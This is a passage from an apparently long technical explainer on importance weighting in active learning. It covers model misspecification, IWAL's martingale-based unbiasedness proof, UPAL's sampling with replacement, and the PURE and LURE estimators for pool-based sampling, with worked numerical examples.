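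Sloman and colleagues also simulated people choosing between a gamble and no change, using 200 gambles that each had one possible gain and one possible loss. The model assumed expected utility theory, in which a person weights each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, the model learned their preferences faster with active selection than with random sampling. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which distorts probabilities and gives losses extra weight, active selection led to systematically worse predictions. More misspecification again generally meant more harm, though the relationship was weaker. Reward models also predict choices between two options and can be misspecified in the same way.

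These are simulations of small models, and Sloman and colleagues offer no formula for predicting the harm in a new case. They mainly advise testing whether the model class fits. If it might not, they suggest using a more flexible class or mixing some exploratory trials in with the chosen ones. In the parabola example, a few labels from the middle of the interval would be enough to show that labels from the ends alone are misleading.

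### Weighting as a change of target

A developer who has to keep a misspecified model can still decide which population it should fit. Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, bring importance weights into Bayesian inference on these grounds. They work within generalised Bayesian inference, which relaxes Bayes' rule, for example by letting another loss take the place of the likelihood. Their version raises each example's likelihood to the power of its weight. Applied to labels and inputs, it reads

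$$\pi_w(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} m(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)^{w_i},$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior belief and $w_i$ is the example's importance weight. An example with weight 2 counts as if it had occurred twice. An ordinary posterior concentrates on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that produced the data. The weighted one concentrates on those with the smallest divergence from the distribution the analyst cares about. This answers MacKay without disputing his algebra, because the weights change the question that the inference is meant to settle.

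The spread of the weighted posterior does not generally match the real uncertainty, so Thomas and colleagues apply a separate correction to its intervals. The weights also have to be accurate. In one simulation, they estimated the mean of a population centred on 1 from 200 observations of a source centred on 0 and twice as spread out. Without weights, the estimate was too low by about 1, and the 90% intervals never contained the true mean in 100 runs. Exact weights removed the bias and gave a typical error of 0.07, compared with 0.13 from 50 unbiased observations alone. When a classifier had to estimate the weights, the typical error was 1.11, slightly worse than the 1.02 without any correction. An active learner that samples at random can get accurate weights more easily than most users of such weights, because it sets its own selection probabilities and can record them.

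Even exact weights work poorly if they vary too much. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need* proves that weighted likelihood achieves the best possible worst-case rate under certain kinds of misspecification, but only when the weights have an upper limit. In the parabola example, a weight of $1/(2x)$ makes the expected loss equal the population risk again, so the best line again has slope 1 and intercept −1/6. But this weight grows without limit near $x = 0$, and the weighted loss has infinite variance. If the learner instead drew half its inputs uniformly and half with density $2x$, no weight would exceed 2, and 1,000 labels would have an effective sample size of about 910 by the usual measure.

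## How does importance weighting remove the bias when examples arrive one at a time?

In the parabola example, the learner fixed its sampling density before it saw any labels and computed the weights from that density. Importance-weighted active learning (IWAL) instead lets each arriving example's selection probability depend on everything the learner has seen so far, and the weighted loss is still an unbiased estimate of the population risk. Sugiyama and Bach had already used weights in active learning, but under narrower conditions.

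In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama studied regression with a weighted combination of fixed functions. The method chooses a sampling density before requesting any labels, then fits the model by least squares with an importance weight on each squared error. In one test, the true function was $1 - x + x^2 + a x^3$ plus noise and the model was a quadratic, so $a$ controls the misspecification. Each learner received 100 labels. The table gives the average error over 100 runs, multiplied by 1,000.

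| Method | $a = 0$ | $a = 0.04$ | $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, weighted | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| Active, unweighted | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
| Random | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |

When the model is correct, weighting raises the error by about half. With $a = 0.04$ the true curve looks almost the same as the quadratic, yet the unweighted learner already does worse than random sampling. Each active method picked the density that suited its own fitting method, so the two rows differ in more than the weights. Sugiyama (2006) tested a refined version on eight benchmark datasets in a longer paper, *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression Based on Conditional Expectation of Generalization Error*. The weighted method had a lower error than random sampling on all eight. The unweighted method was the best of all on three datasets but worse than random sampling on four, by as much as 70%.

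Bach, in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, allowed the sampling density to change with the current fit. The analysis covers logistic regression and related models, but the proof for adaptive sampling assumes that the model is correct, and in that case training needs no weights in the long run. In Bach's simulations, selecting each example as if all new examples would have equal weight worked better than selecting it as if they would have full importance weights.

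These papers left open the most useful case, a learner that adapts while its model is wrong. Sugiyama's method needs the population density of the inputs, or a good estimate of it, and Sugiyama concedes that the theory fails for a badly misspecified model. Both analyses are asymptotic, so a developer can't use them to work out how many labels are enough.

### A coin flip for every example

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), which appeared at a conference in 2009, closed this gap with a scheme for the stream setting. The learner has a class $H$ of candidate models, called hypotheses, and a loss between 0 and 1. For each arriving example $x_t$, it takes four steps.

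1. It computes a selection probability $p_t$ from $x_t$ and the history so far. The paper calls the rule for doing this a rejection threshold.
2. It flips a coin that lands heads with probability $p_t$.
3. On heads, it requests the label $y_t$ and stores the example with weight $1/p_t$. On tails, it moves on without the label.
4. It selects the hypothesis with the lowest total weighted loss on the stored examples.

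Let $Q_t$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After $T$ arrivals, the estimated risk of a hypothesis $h$ is

$$\hat R_w(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,L(y_t, h(x_t)).$$

The weighted estimate divides by the number of examples that arrived, not the number labeled. For a stream version of the four-item pool, suppose three quarters of arrivals are easy, with a loss of 0.1, and one quarter are hard, with a loss of 0.9, so the risk is 0.3. The learner requests labels for hard examples with probability 0.9 and for easy ones with probability 0.3. Out of 1,000 arrivals, it expects to label 225 hard examples and 225 easy ones, and their unweighted average loss is 0.5. Each hard label has weight 1/0.9, so the 225 hard labels count as 250 arrivals. Each easy label has weight 1/0.3, so the 225 easy labels count as 750. The weighted estimate is $(250 \times 0.9 + 750 \times 0.1)/1000 = 0.3$.

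The stream delivers inputs at their population rates, so the only distortion comes from the learner's random decision whether to request each label. The learner chooses the probability of each request itself, so it doesn't need to know how common hard examples are. Sugiyama's method, by contrast, requires a known input density.

### Why adaptive choices do no harm

The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes two lines. Fix a hypothesis $h$ with population risk $r(h)$ and consider one arrival:

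$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{Q_t}{p_t}L(y_t,h(x_t))\,\Big|\,\text{past}, x_t, y_t\Big] = \tfrac{p_t}{p_t}L(y_t,h(x_t)) = L(y_t,h(x_t)),$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(y_t,h(x_t))\,\big|\,\text{past}\big] = r(h).$$

The first line averages over the coin alone, which requires $p_t$ to be positive and the coin to be independent of the label given the past and $x_t$. The second line holds because each arrival is a fresh draw from the population. Draws without replacement from a pool violate this condition and require different weights. An annotator who skips confusing examples can invalidate the first line, because the chance of obtaining a label is then lower than the recorded $p_t$ and the weight is too small.

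The terms of the sum are not independent, since an early label can change every later probability. But whatever $p_t$ the learner picks, it picks it before the coin lands, and the expected contribution of the next example is still $r(h)$. The accumulated error,

$$Z_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{Q_t}{p_t}L(y_t,h(x_t)) - r(h)\Big),$$

is therefore a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game have the same property. The gambler may change the stakes after each result, but no staking system gives the next round a positive expected gain.

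Changing the stakes can still make the winnings swing more widely, and the same is true of small selection probabilities. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to drift when its steps are bounded. If $p_t$ never falls below some $p_{\min}$, no step exceeds $1/p_{\min}$. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this to prove their first theorem. For a finite class of $|H|$ hypotheses and any distribution of the data, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

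$$\max_{h\in H}\big|\hat R_w(h) - r(h)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}.$$

The bound has to cover all hypotheses because training picks the one with the lowest estimated loss, and that estimate is no longer unbiased once it has been used to make the choice. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so the learner converges to the best hypothesis in the class even if every hypothesis is wrong. Sugiyama and Bach had no such result for adaptive learners.

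This guarantee protects against failure but does not ensure that the learner needs fewer labels than ordinary supervised learning. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that it needs at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many, or 200 times as many when $p_{\min} = 0.1$. With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound after 100,000 arrivals is 0.15 for $p_{\min} = 0.1$, compared with 0.015 for a learner that requests every label.

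### Setting the probability by the spread of losses

The scheme works with any rule for $p_t$, but a bad rule can waste labels or produce enormous weights. The paper's own rule, loss-weighting, begins with the whole class and gradually discards hypotheses. After $t$ arrivals, it drops every hypothesis whose weighted loss exceeds the lowest one by more than a margin

$$\Delta_t = \sqrt{\frac{8}{t}\ln\frac{2t(t+1)|H|^2}{\delta}}.$$

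Let $H_t$ be the set of hypotheses that remain when $x_t$ arrives. The selection probability is the largest difference that any label could make between two of them:

$$p_t = \max_{f,g\in H_t}\ \max_{y}\ \big[L(y,f(x_t)) - L(y,g(x_t))\big].$$

If the loss counts errors, the probability is 1 when the remaining hypotheses disagree about $x_t$ and 0 when they agree, so the rule works much like Dasgupta's algorithm for thresholds. With a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss scaled to between 0 and 1, the probability can take any value in between.

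A probability of zero violates the condition for an unbiased estimate of a single hypothesis's loss, but the estimated differences between the remaining hypotheses stay unbiased. If $p_t = 0$, all of these hypotheses have the same loss on $x_t$ whatever its label is, so omitting $x_t$ affects every estimate equally, as with the inferred labels in Dasgupta's algorithm.

The same reasoning explains why the variance stays under control without a minimum probability. An example gets a large weight only when the remaining hypotheses have similar losses on it. Suppose their losses at some input differ by at most 0.02. The learner requests the label with probability 0.02, and if it does, the weight is 50. This weight multiplies a difference of at most 0.02, so the example can shift the comparison between two hypotheses by no more than 1. Two hypotheses that are still in the set at time $T$ were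 in it at every earlier step, so this limit holds for every term in the sum.

From this, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never discards the best hypothesis and never chooses one that is worse by more than $2\Delta_{T-1}$. A supervised learner with labels for all $T$ examples gets the same guarantee, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The constants are large. With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin after 10,000 arrivals is still 0.17, so a learner that followed the formula exactly would discard only very poor hypotheses.

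### How many labels does the learner request?

The expected number of labels is the expected sum of the selection probabilities, so savings depend on how quickly the remaining hypotheses come to agree. If $r^*$ is the lowest risk in the class, the expected number of labels after $T$ arrivals is at most

$$4\theta K\Big(r^*T + O\big(\sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)}\big)\Big).$$

The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ describes how widely the disagreements of nearly optimal hypotheses spread over the inputs. It is 2 for thresholds on a line, because a threshold that differs from the best one on 1% of the population can lie on either side of it, so all such thresholds together put 2% in doubt. The slope asymmetry $K$ measures how unevenly a change in prediction affects the loss under the two possible labels, and it is 1 if the loss counts errors. With that loss, a threshold problem with a best error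 rate of 2.5% has a leading term of $4 \times 2 \times 0.025 = 20\%$ of the stream.

Other losses can make the bound useless. For the logistic loss with scores between −3 and 3, $K$ may be as high as 21. Even with $\theta = 2$, the bound then exceeds the length of the stream once $r^*$ is above 0.6%. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, $K$ is infinite. The learner may still save labels in such cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues give an example with infinite $K$ in which every hypothesis makes the same prediction on all but a fraction $\beta$ of the population, and the learner needs only that fraction of the labels.

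No active learner can avoid the term $r^*T$ in the worst case. For classification with best error rate $\nu$, the paper strengthens the earlier lower bound of about $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to $d\,\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A supervised learner with $T$ labels gets within roughly $\varepsilon = \sqrt{d\nu/T}$ of the best error rate, and substituting this $\varepsilon$ into the lower bound gives $\nu T$.

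The proof uses one common input with an obvious label and $d-1$ rare inputs with very noisy labels. For a best error rate of 10% and a margin of 1%, the rare inputs together make up 24% of the population, and each one's labels split about 58 to 42. A learner needs on the order of 140 labels at a rare input to find out which label is more common there. An active learner can save labels only by not requesting the common input's label repeatedly, because choosing which inputs to label doesn't make a noisy label more informative.

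For many years, no one knew whether the factor $\theta$ was also unavoidable. When $\theta$ is large, a bound like IWAL's may show no advantage over random sampling. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that a different algorithm removes $\theta$ from the leading term, which is then always smaller than the one for supervised learning by a factor proportional to the best error rate. In principle, every hypothesis class can therefore benefit from active learning, even when no hypothesis in the class is correct.

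### Experiments with IWAL

Beygelzimer and colleagues first tested loss-weighting on a linear classifier with logistic loss that distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST. They used 1,000 training images of each digit, reduced to 25 numerical features per image. For a linear model and a convex loss, finding the spread of losses is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. The implementation replaced $\Delta_t$ with simpler margins such as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and enforced only the most recent condition for staying in $H_t$ instead of all of them. The learner reached about the same test error as a supervised learner with all 2,000 labels, and it requested fewer than a third of them.

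The second implementation works with any training algorithm. It labels the first tenth of the data and trains ten decision trees on random resamples of it. For each later example, the selection probability is

$$p_t = p_{\min} + (1-p_{\min})\times(\text{largest difference in loss between two trees}),$$

with $p_{\min} = 0.1$. Since the loss counts errors, the learner always requests a label when the trees disagree, and requests one label in ten when they agree. All weights are therefore 1 or 10. The final model is a single decision tree, trained on a random subset that keeps each labelled example with a probability in proportion to its weight. On the same digits, this version matched the supervised learner with 65.6% of the labels. The table shows five further datasets.

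| Dataset | IWAL error | Supervised error | Labels requested | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40% | 2,000 |
| letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75.0% | 6,000 |
| pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 67.6% | 230 |
| spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44.2% | 1,380 |
| yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82.2% | 500 |

Most of these differences in error are small enough to be due to chance. Even the largest, on pima, amounts to seven test examples. So IWAL did about as well as the supervised learner while requesting between 40% and 82% of the labels.

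It is less clear how much of this saving comes from the choice of examples. The supervised learner in the table had labels for every training example. If its error had levelled off before it had used them all, a random 40% of the labels might have done just as well. The table doesn't include a learner trained on a random sample of that size, or an active learner without weights. The experiments are therefore better evidence that IWAL is safe and practical than that it beats random sampling with the same number of labels, and they don't measure the separate effect of the weights.

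### Replacing the set of survivors with a training algorithm

In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) set out to solve several problems caused by loss-weighting's dependence on $H_t$, the set of surviving hypotheses. Keeping track of this set is hard for linear models and appears intractable for neural networks and decision trees. It is also brittle, since a single numerical error may permanently discard the best hypothesis. A learner that never requests labels where the surviving hypotheses agree also collects data that may mislead any other kind of model later trained on it. Finally, they point out that the earlier analysis's bound on the number of labels applies only when the learner picks its hypothesis from $H_t$, whereas the general scheme picks from the whole class.

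The 2010 algorithm needs only an error-minimisation oracle, which is an idealised training algorithm that returns the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error. For each new example $x_k$, the learner calls it twice. The first call returns the best hypothesis so far. The second returns the best hypothesis among those that give $x_k$ the opposite label. The gap $G_k$ between their weighted errors measures how strongly the existing labels support the current prediction for $x_k$. If the gap is small, the learner always requests the label. Otherwise the selection probability is roughly

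$$P_k \approx \min\Big\{1,\ \Big(\frac{1}{G_k^2}+\frac{1}{G_k}\Big)\frac{C_0\log k}{k-1}\Big\},$$

where $C_0$ controls how cautious the learner is. With the settings from the paper's experiments, after 10,000 examples the learner always requests a label if the gap is below 0.09. At a gap of 0.2, it requests one about a quarter of the time.

This probability is never zero, so the weighted sample gives an unbiased estimate of the risk of any fixed model, including models outside the class that guided the selection. A developer can therefore reuse the labels after switching to another kind of model. The learner also never rules out any model permanently, because each call to the oracle searches the whole class again.

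Small selection probabilities again produce large weights, and the proof handles them much as the proof for loss-weighting does. With high probability, the selection probability was at least one half wherever the learner's final hypothesis and the best one disagree, so no weight above 2 affects the comparison between them. After $n$ arrivals, the final hypothesis has roughly the same error guarantee as a supervised learner with $n$ labels. The expected number of labels is about $2\theta\nu n$ plus a term that grows more slowly than $n$. The analysis covers only classification error, whereas loss-weighting also handles other losses, such as logistic loss.

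The same paper improves on the first theorem's dependence on $p_{\min}$. The earlier proof used only the largest possible size of a weighted loss, $1/p_{\min}$. But each weighted loss appears only with probability $p_t$, which keeps its variance, given the example and its label, below $1/p_t$. Accounting for this makes the main term of the error bound grow with $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$ instead of $1/p_{\min}$. For $p_{\min} = 0.1$, the number of examples needed then increases by a factor of about 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

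In their experiments, Beygelzimer and colleagues used an ordinary decision-tree program as the oracle and got the alternative hypothesis by changing the label of the leaf that contained the new example. This time they compared active and supervised learners with the same number of labels. The active learner did much better on KDDCUP99, a standard dataset of network connections, and moderately better on all ten MNIST digits, but hardly improved on random labelling for 3s against 5s. The earlier decision-tree version had seemed to save a third of the labels on that last task, though with a different algorithm and amount of data. Part of that saving may well have been labels that a supervised learner didn't need either. The results also fit the theory, since the unavoidable term grows with the best error rate and the network data are much less noisy than the 3s and 5s.

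### A bound for the trained model

All these guarantees become looser as the hypothesis class grows, through $\ln|H|$ or a similar quantity. They are very loose for a large neural network because they must cover every function the network could represent. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, instead measure how much a particular training procedure retains about the examples it received.

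For the proof, they imagine that two examples are available at each step, both drawn from the population. A fair coin $U_t$ decides which one enters the learner's stream, and the learner never sees the other. Suppose somebody looks at the final model's weighted loss on the first example of the pair. If the model has overfitted, a low loss suggests that this example was in the stream. The mutual information $I_t$ measures how much the loss reveals about the coin, given the pair and the learner's earlier history. It is zero if the loss reveals nothing, and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it reveals the coin completely. For a final model $W$,

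$$\Big|\mathbb{E}[r(W)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat R_w(W)]\Big| \le \frac{2}{p_{\min}T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{2I_t}.$$

Earlier bounds of this kind assumed independent training data. An active learner's data are not independent, since changing one early example could change all later requests. Futami and Fujisawa avoid this assumption by measuring the information at each step and holding fixed only what the learner has already seen.

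The left-hand side is the overfitting bias that remains after the weights have removed active learning bias. The bound is small when the learner retains little about individual examples, however large the class is. But with $p_{\min} = 0.1$, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 requires an $I_t$ of about 0.00001 at a typical step, and a model that memorises its training data would far exceed that. The bound also requires a positive $p_{\min}$, so it doesn't cover the original form of loss-weighting, which can assign a probability of zero. For bounded losses, it limits the average gap over many runs, and Futami and Fujisawa leave high-probability guarantees for a single run as an open problem.

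## How can labels drawn from a fixed pool be weighted without bias?

The proof that IWAL's estimate is unbiased assumes that every item is a fresh draw from the population, but a fixed pool can supply only a limited number of these. Once a learner labels an item and sets it aside, it cannot draw that item again, so a learner that favours hard items leaves easier and easier ones behind. The learner can avoid this by returning each item to the pool after drawing it. Otherwise, it needs weights that account for the missing items.

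### Putting labelled items back

Ganti and Gray (2012), in *UPAL*, chose to put items back. The name stands for unbiased pool-based active learning. In round $t$, the learner gives each of the $N$ items in the pool, labelled or not, a selection probability $q_t(i)$ and draws one item, $I_t$. If the item is new, an annotator labels it. Otherwise the learner reuses the stored label. After $T$ rounds, the estimated risk of a model with loss $\ell_i$ on item $i$ is

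$$\hat R_{\text{UPAL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\ell_{I_t}}{N\,q_t(I_t)}.$$

The expected value of the next term is $\sum_i q_t(i)\,\ell_i/(N q_t(i)) = \bar\ell$, the mean loss of the pool, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The accumulated error is therefore a martingale, as in IWAL, and the learner can base its sampling probabilities on everything it has seen so far.

UPAL draws uncertain items more often. It measures uncertainty by the entropy $H_i$ of the current classifier's prediction, which is 0.69 when the two classes are equally likely and 0.056 when one has a probability of 99%. The selection probability is

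$$q_t(i) = \frac{1}{N\,t^{1/4}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{t^{1/4}}\Big)\frac{H_i}{\sum_j H_j}.$$

The first term guarantees every item a minimum chance of being drawn. It makes the first draw uniform, and it still spreads half the probability evenly in round 16 and a tenth in round 10,000. No weight can exceed $t^{1/4}$, which is 10 in round 10,000. After each draw, the learner refits a linear classifier by minimising the weighted loss. *Optimal sampling in unbiased active learning* (2020) argues that sampling in proportion to label uncertainty leads to suboptimal predictions, and reports that uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling on some datasets.

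Redrawing a labelled item requires no annotation, but it uses a round of scoring and training without adding a new label. Suppose that 20 very uncertain items in a pool of 10,000 share half the sampling probability and the other 9,980 share the rest. A hundred draws would then label only about 68 different items. Farquhar and colleagues object that retraining on duplicates is wasteful or impossible, depending on the setting, and that UPAL gives too much weight to items it happens to draw early. Ganti and Gray do not establish how many different items are labelled in a given number of rounds.

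Redraws can also bias the estimate when the budget counts different labels. The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the number of rounds is fixed in advance, but the algorithm stops once it has collected enough different labels, so the number of rounds depends on which items it draws. In the pool with three easy items (loss 0.1) and one hard one (loss 0.9), suppose the learner draws the hard item with probability 1/2 and each easy item with probability 1/6 in every round. If it stops at its second different label, the expected estimate is 0.284, but the pool's mean loss is 0.3.

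Ganti and Gray also prove that UPAL is consistent, but only when the loss is squared error and the labels follow a linear function of the inputs plus bounded noise with mean zero. This is the well-specified case, in which training needs no weights in the long run. The inputs must also satisfy conditions that rule out redundant features and extreme values. The abstract of the published conference version, *UPAL* (2012), mentions only the noiseless case.

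The bound on the excess risk contains the term $N/\sqrt{T}$, so it is small only when the number of rounds $T$ is much larger than the square of the pool size $N$. For a pool of 1,000 items, $N/\sqrt{T}$ is still 1 after a million rounds. By then the floor alone would have made the learner draw each item about 42 times on average, so the learner would almost certainly have labelled the whole pool. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect UPAL to save labels.

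The experiments are more encouraging, though mixed. Over the first 300 queries, UPAL had a clearly lower error than an ordinary learner trained on randomly chosen items when telling handwritten 3s from 5s and on the Statlog dataset. On the Abalone and Whitewine datasets, the ordinary learner did about as well or better. To show the effect of weighting, Ganti and Gray added a learner that drew unlabelled items uniformly and used no weights. But uniform draws need no weights, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of weighting. That learner also did far worse than the ordinary one on Abalone and Whitewine. Since both should have been labelling random items, the gap suggests that their implementations differed in some other way.

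### Why ordinary weights fail without replacement

Most active learners never draw the same item twice. Ganti and Gray considered this option but allowed repeat draws, because the weighted risk might otherwise be biased. Sampling without repeats does bias the weighted risk when the importance weights are the ordinary ones.

Let $q_m(i)$ be the probability of selecting item $i$ at draw $m$, given all earlier draws. It is zero for items that already have labels, and it sums to 1 over the $N-m+1$ items that remain. The ordinary weight for the item drawn is $w_m = 1/(N q_m(I_m))$. Given the earlier draws, the expected weighted loss is

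$$\mathbb{E}[w_m \ell_{I_m} \mid \text{past}] = \sum_{i\ \text{remaining}} q_m(i)\,\frac{\ell_i}{N q_m(i)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{remaining}} \ell_i.$$

The selection probabilities cancel correctly, but the sum no longer covers the whole pool. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) cites the need to sample without replacement as the reason importance sampling does not apply directly to a pool.

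In the four-item pool, the first weighted loss has the correct expected value, 0.3. The expected value of the second depends on which item was drawn first. If the learner drew the hard item, the three easy ones remain and the expected value is $0.3/4 = 0.075$. If it drew an easy item, the remaining losses add up to 1.1 and the expected value is 0.275. The two cases are equally likely, so the second weighted loss averages 0.175. The estimate from two labels therefore has expected value $(0.3+0.175)/2 = 0.2375$.

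The unweighted average was too high, at 0.42, and the weighted average is too low. Further labels increase the error. With all four items labelled, a plain average gives the pool's mean loss of exactly 0.3, but the expected value of the weighted average is 0.15. Replacing $N$ in the weight with the number of remaining items still leaves a bias, because the second term then estimates the mean loss of only those items. The expected estimate from two labels is then 0.267.

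### Adding back the known losses

The losses missing from the sum are those of the items that already have labels, so the learner can compute them and add them back. Farquhar and colleagues define

$$a_m = w_m\,\ell_{I_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{I_t}.$$

Given the earlier draws, the first part has an expected value equal to the remaining items' contribution to the pool mean, and the second part is exactly the labelled items' contribution. Together they give $\mathbb{E}[a_m \mid \text{past}] = \bar\ell$ at every draw, however the learner chose its probabilities. The plain unbiased risk estimator, PURE, is the average of these terms:

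$$\hat R_{\text{PURE}} = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_M}{M} = \frac{u_1\,\ell_{I_1} + \dots + u_M\,\ell_{I_M}}{M}, \qquad u_m = \frac{1}{N q_m(I_m)} + \frac{M-m}{N}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of labels, $N$ is the size of the pool, $I_m$ is the item selected at draw $m$, $\ell_{I_m}$ is the model's loss on that item, and $q_m(I_m)$ is the probability of selecting it at that draw. The weight $u_m$ is the total coefficient of that loss. The loss appears once with its ordinary weight and again with weight $1/N$ in each of the $M-m$ later terms.

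Survey statisticians had used the same idea in the 1950s. Raj's 1956 estimator of a population total also adds a reweighted new draw to the known part of the total. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, derived a similar estimator for a different purpose and then traced it to Raj's work and to Murthy's 1957 work on population totals.

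In the four-item pool, $a_1$ is 0.45 if the learner draws the hard item first and 0.15 if it draws an easy one. Suppose it draws the hard item and then an easy one. The easy item had probability 1/3 of being drawn second, so its weight is $1/(4 \times 1/3) = 0.75$ and its weighted loss is 0.075. Adding a quarter of the hard item's loss, 0.225, gives $a_2 = 0.3$. The PURE estimate is $(0.45+0.3)/2 = 0.375$ for this sequence and averages exactly 0.3 over all possible draws.

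### Levelling the weights

PURE's weights depend on the order of the draws even when order should not matter. If the learner selects uniformly at random, the plain average is unbiased, but PURE still gives the item at position $m$ a weight of $1 + (M-2m+1)/N$. With a pool of 100 and ten labels, the weights fall from 1.09 for the first item to 0.91 for the last. With all 100 items labelled, they fall from 1.99 to 0.01, so PURE's estimate generally differs from the pool mean even though every loss is known.

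The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) removes this dependence. Every $a_m$ has expected value $\bar\ell$, so any weighted average of them is unbiased if its coefficients $c_m$ do not depend on the data or on which items were drawn. Farquhar and colleagues choose the coefficients so that the weight on each position has expected value one.

If the $c_m$ add up to $M$, the estimate is $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m c_m a_m$, and the total weight on the item at position $m$ is

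$$v_m = c_m w_m + \frac{c_{m+1} + \dots + c_M}{N}.$$

The expected value of $w_m$ is $(N-m+1)/N$, because each of the $N-m+1$ remaining items contributes $q_m(i) \times 1/(N q_m(i)) = 1/N$. Setting the expected value of $v_m$ to 1 and multiplying by $N$ therefore gives one equation for each position:

$$(N-m+1)\,c_m + c_{m+1} + \dots + c_M = N.$$

At the last position only the first term is left, so $c_M = N/(N-M+1)$. Subtracting each equation from the one before it gives $(N-m+1)\,c_m = (N-m-1)\,c_{m+1}$, so each coefficient follows from the next. For $M<N$, the solution is

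$$c_m = \frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)},$$

and these coefficients do add up to $M$. Putting them into $v_m$ gives the estimator:

$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{v_1\,\ell_{I_1} + \dots + v_M\,\ell_{I_M}}{M}, \qquad v_m = 1 + (b_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}, \qquad b_m = \frac{1/(N-m+1)}{q_m(I_m)}.$$

The other symbols are the same as for PURE. The ratio $b_m$ divides the item's chance in a uniform draw from the remaining items by its actual selection probability. If the two are equal, both the ratio and the weight are 1. The ratio is below 1 for items the learner favoured and above 1 for items it was unlikely to select. The factor $(N-M)/(N-m)$ shrinks the correction as the learner labels more of the pool. Once the learner has labelled the whole pool, every weight is 1 and LURE equals the pool mean.

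The coefficients increase with $m$ because later terms contain more known losses and leave less to estimate. They rise from about 0.5 to about 2 when half of a large pool is labelled, but all lie within about 0.1% of 1 when a thousandth of it is labelled, in which case PURE and LURE hardly differ.

In the four-item pool with two labels, $c_1 = 2/3$ and $c_2 = 4/3$. The table shows every possible result. "Ordinary weights" means the average of $w_m \ell_{I_m}$ with nothing added back.

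| Draws | Probability | Unweighted | Ordinary weights | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, then easy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2625 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| Easy, then hard | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.2625 | 0.275 | 0.317 |
| Easy, then easy | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1375 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Expected value | | 0.42 | 0.2375 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.076 |

PURE and LURE both recover the true mean of 0.3, and both scatter less than the unweighted average. The reduction in scatter doesn't hold for every selection rule, because it depends on how well the probabilities track the losses. Ordinary weights give the estimate with the least scatter, but its expected value is wrong. Their root mean squared error, which includes both bias and scatter, is 0.080, compared with 0.087 for PURE and 0.076 for LURE. So in a pool this small, being unbiased doesn't make PURE more accurate than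 ordinary weights. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE over PURE in all cases.

None of the LURE estimates in the table equals the true value, 0.3. When both draws are easy items, the estimate is 0.15, half the true value, and the sample contains no sign of the hard item. Unbiasedness means only that such errors average to zero over many repetitions.

### What the estimators require

Both estimators require the selection probability of each labelled item at the time it was drawn. This probability must reflect everything that influenced the choice, including earlier draws and retraining.

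The learner should store the probabilities and the order of the draws, not the finished weights, because the weights change as labelling continues. If the hard item in the four-item pool is drawn first, its LURE weight is 0.5 after one label, 0.67 after two, 0.83 after three and 1 after four. Items in a random starting set count as the first draws, each with probability $1/(N-m+1)$, so LURE gives them a weight of 1.

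The number of labels should also not depend on the losses found so far. If someone checks the estimate after each label and stops once it is low enough, the reported estimate will be biased, even though the estimate after any fixed number of labels is unbiased.

The losses must come from a model fixed independently of the sample, because neither estimator removes overfitting bias. The model that guides selection can still change after every draw, since it affects only the probabilities.

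Tuning part of the estimator on the same labels creates a similar problem. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues extend LURE with predicted labels. For each acquired point, they take the loss implied by the predicted label, minus the pool average of such losses, and subtract a multiple of this difference from the true loss. The estimate remains unbiased if they fix the multiple in advance, but fitting it to the acquired labels introduces a bias that disappears as labels accumulate.

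### Items that the learner can never choose

Every remaining item must have a nonzero selection probability at every draw. If the learner never selects any item from some set $J$, the expected value of both estimators is

$$\bar\ell - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in J}\ell_i.$$

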